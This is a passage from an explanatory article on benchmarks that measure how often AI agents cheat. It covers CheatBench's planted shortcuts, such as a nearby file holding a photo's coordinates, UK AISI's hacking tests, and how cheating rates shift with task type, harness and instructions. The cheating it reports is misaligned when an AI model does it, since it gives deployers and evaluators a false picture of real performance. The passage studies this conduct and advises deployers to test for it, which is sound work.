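A rival ranking shows how much the figures depend on the test. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult tasks in ten categories and planted a way to cheat in most of them. In one task, the agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, while a nearby file held the coordinates. Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were near the bottom again, at 75% and 78%. But GPT-6 Astra scored 47%, although Gray Swan's announcement puts it among the models with rates below 10%. Neither figure is the rate at which GPT-6 Astra cheats in general. The UK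 AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cheating, in tests of hacking skills. All five models it studied tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its detection program may miss some cheating.

An average can hide the results that matter to a particular buyer. In Phan and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 cheated on 62% of the mathematical research tasks and none of the software engineering ones. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on all the office tasks but only 2% of the board games. A consultancy and a software company would therefore need to check results for different kinds of tasks.

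The buyer's setup can change the result even more. When the researchers moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's harness to a general one, its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%. Changing one sentence in the instructions for a chess task sharply reduced cheating. Telling agents to do their own work also often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told this.

Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the researchers planted. A deployer can use the rankings to choose two or three models to test further. It can then plant similar opportunities in its own application, with its own instructions and tools, and see which models take them.
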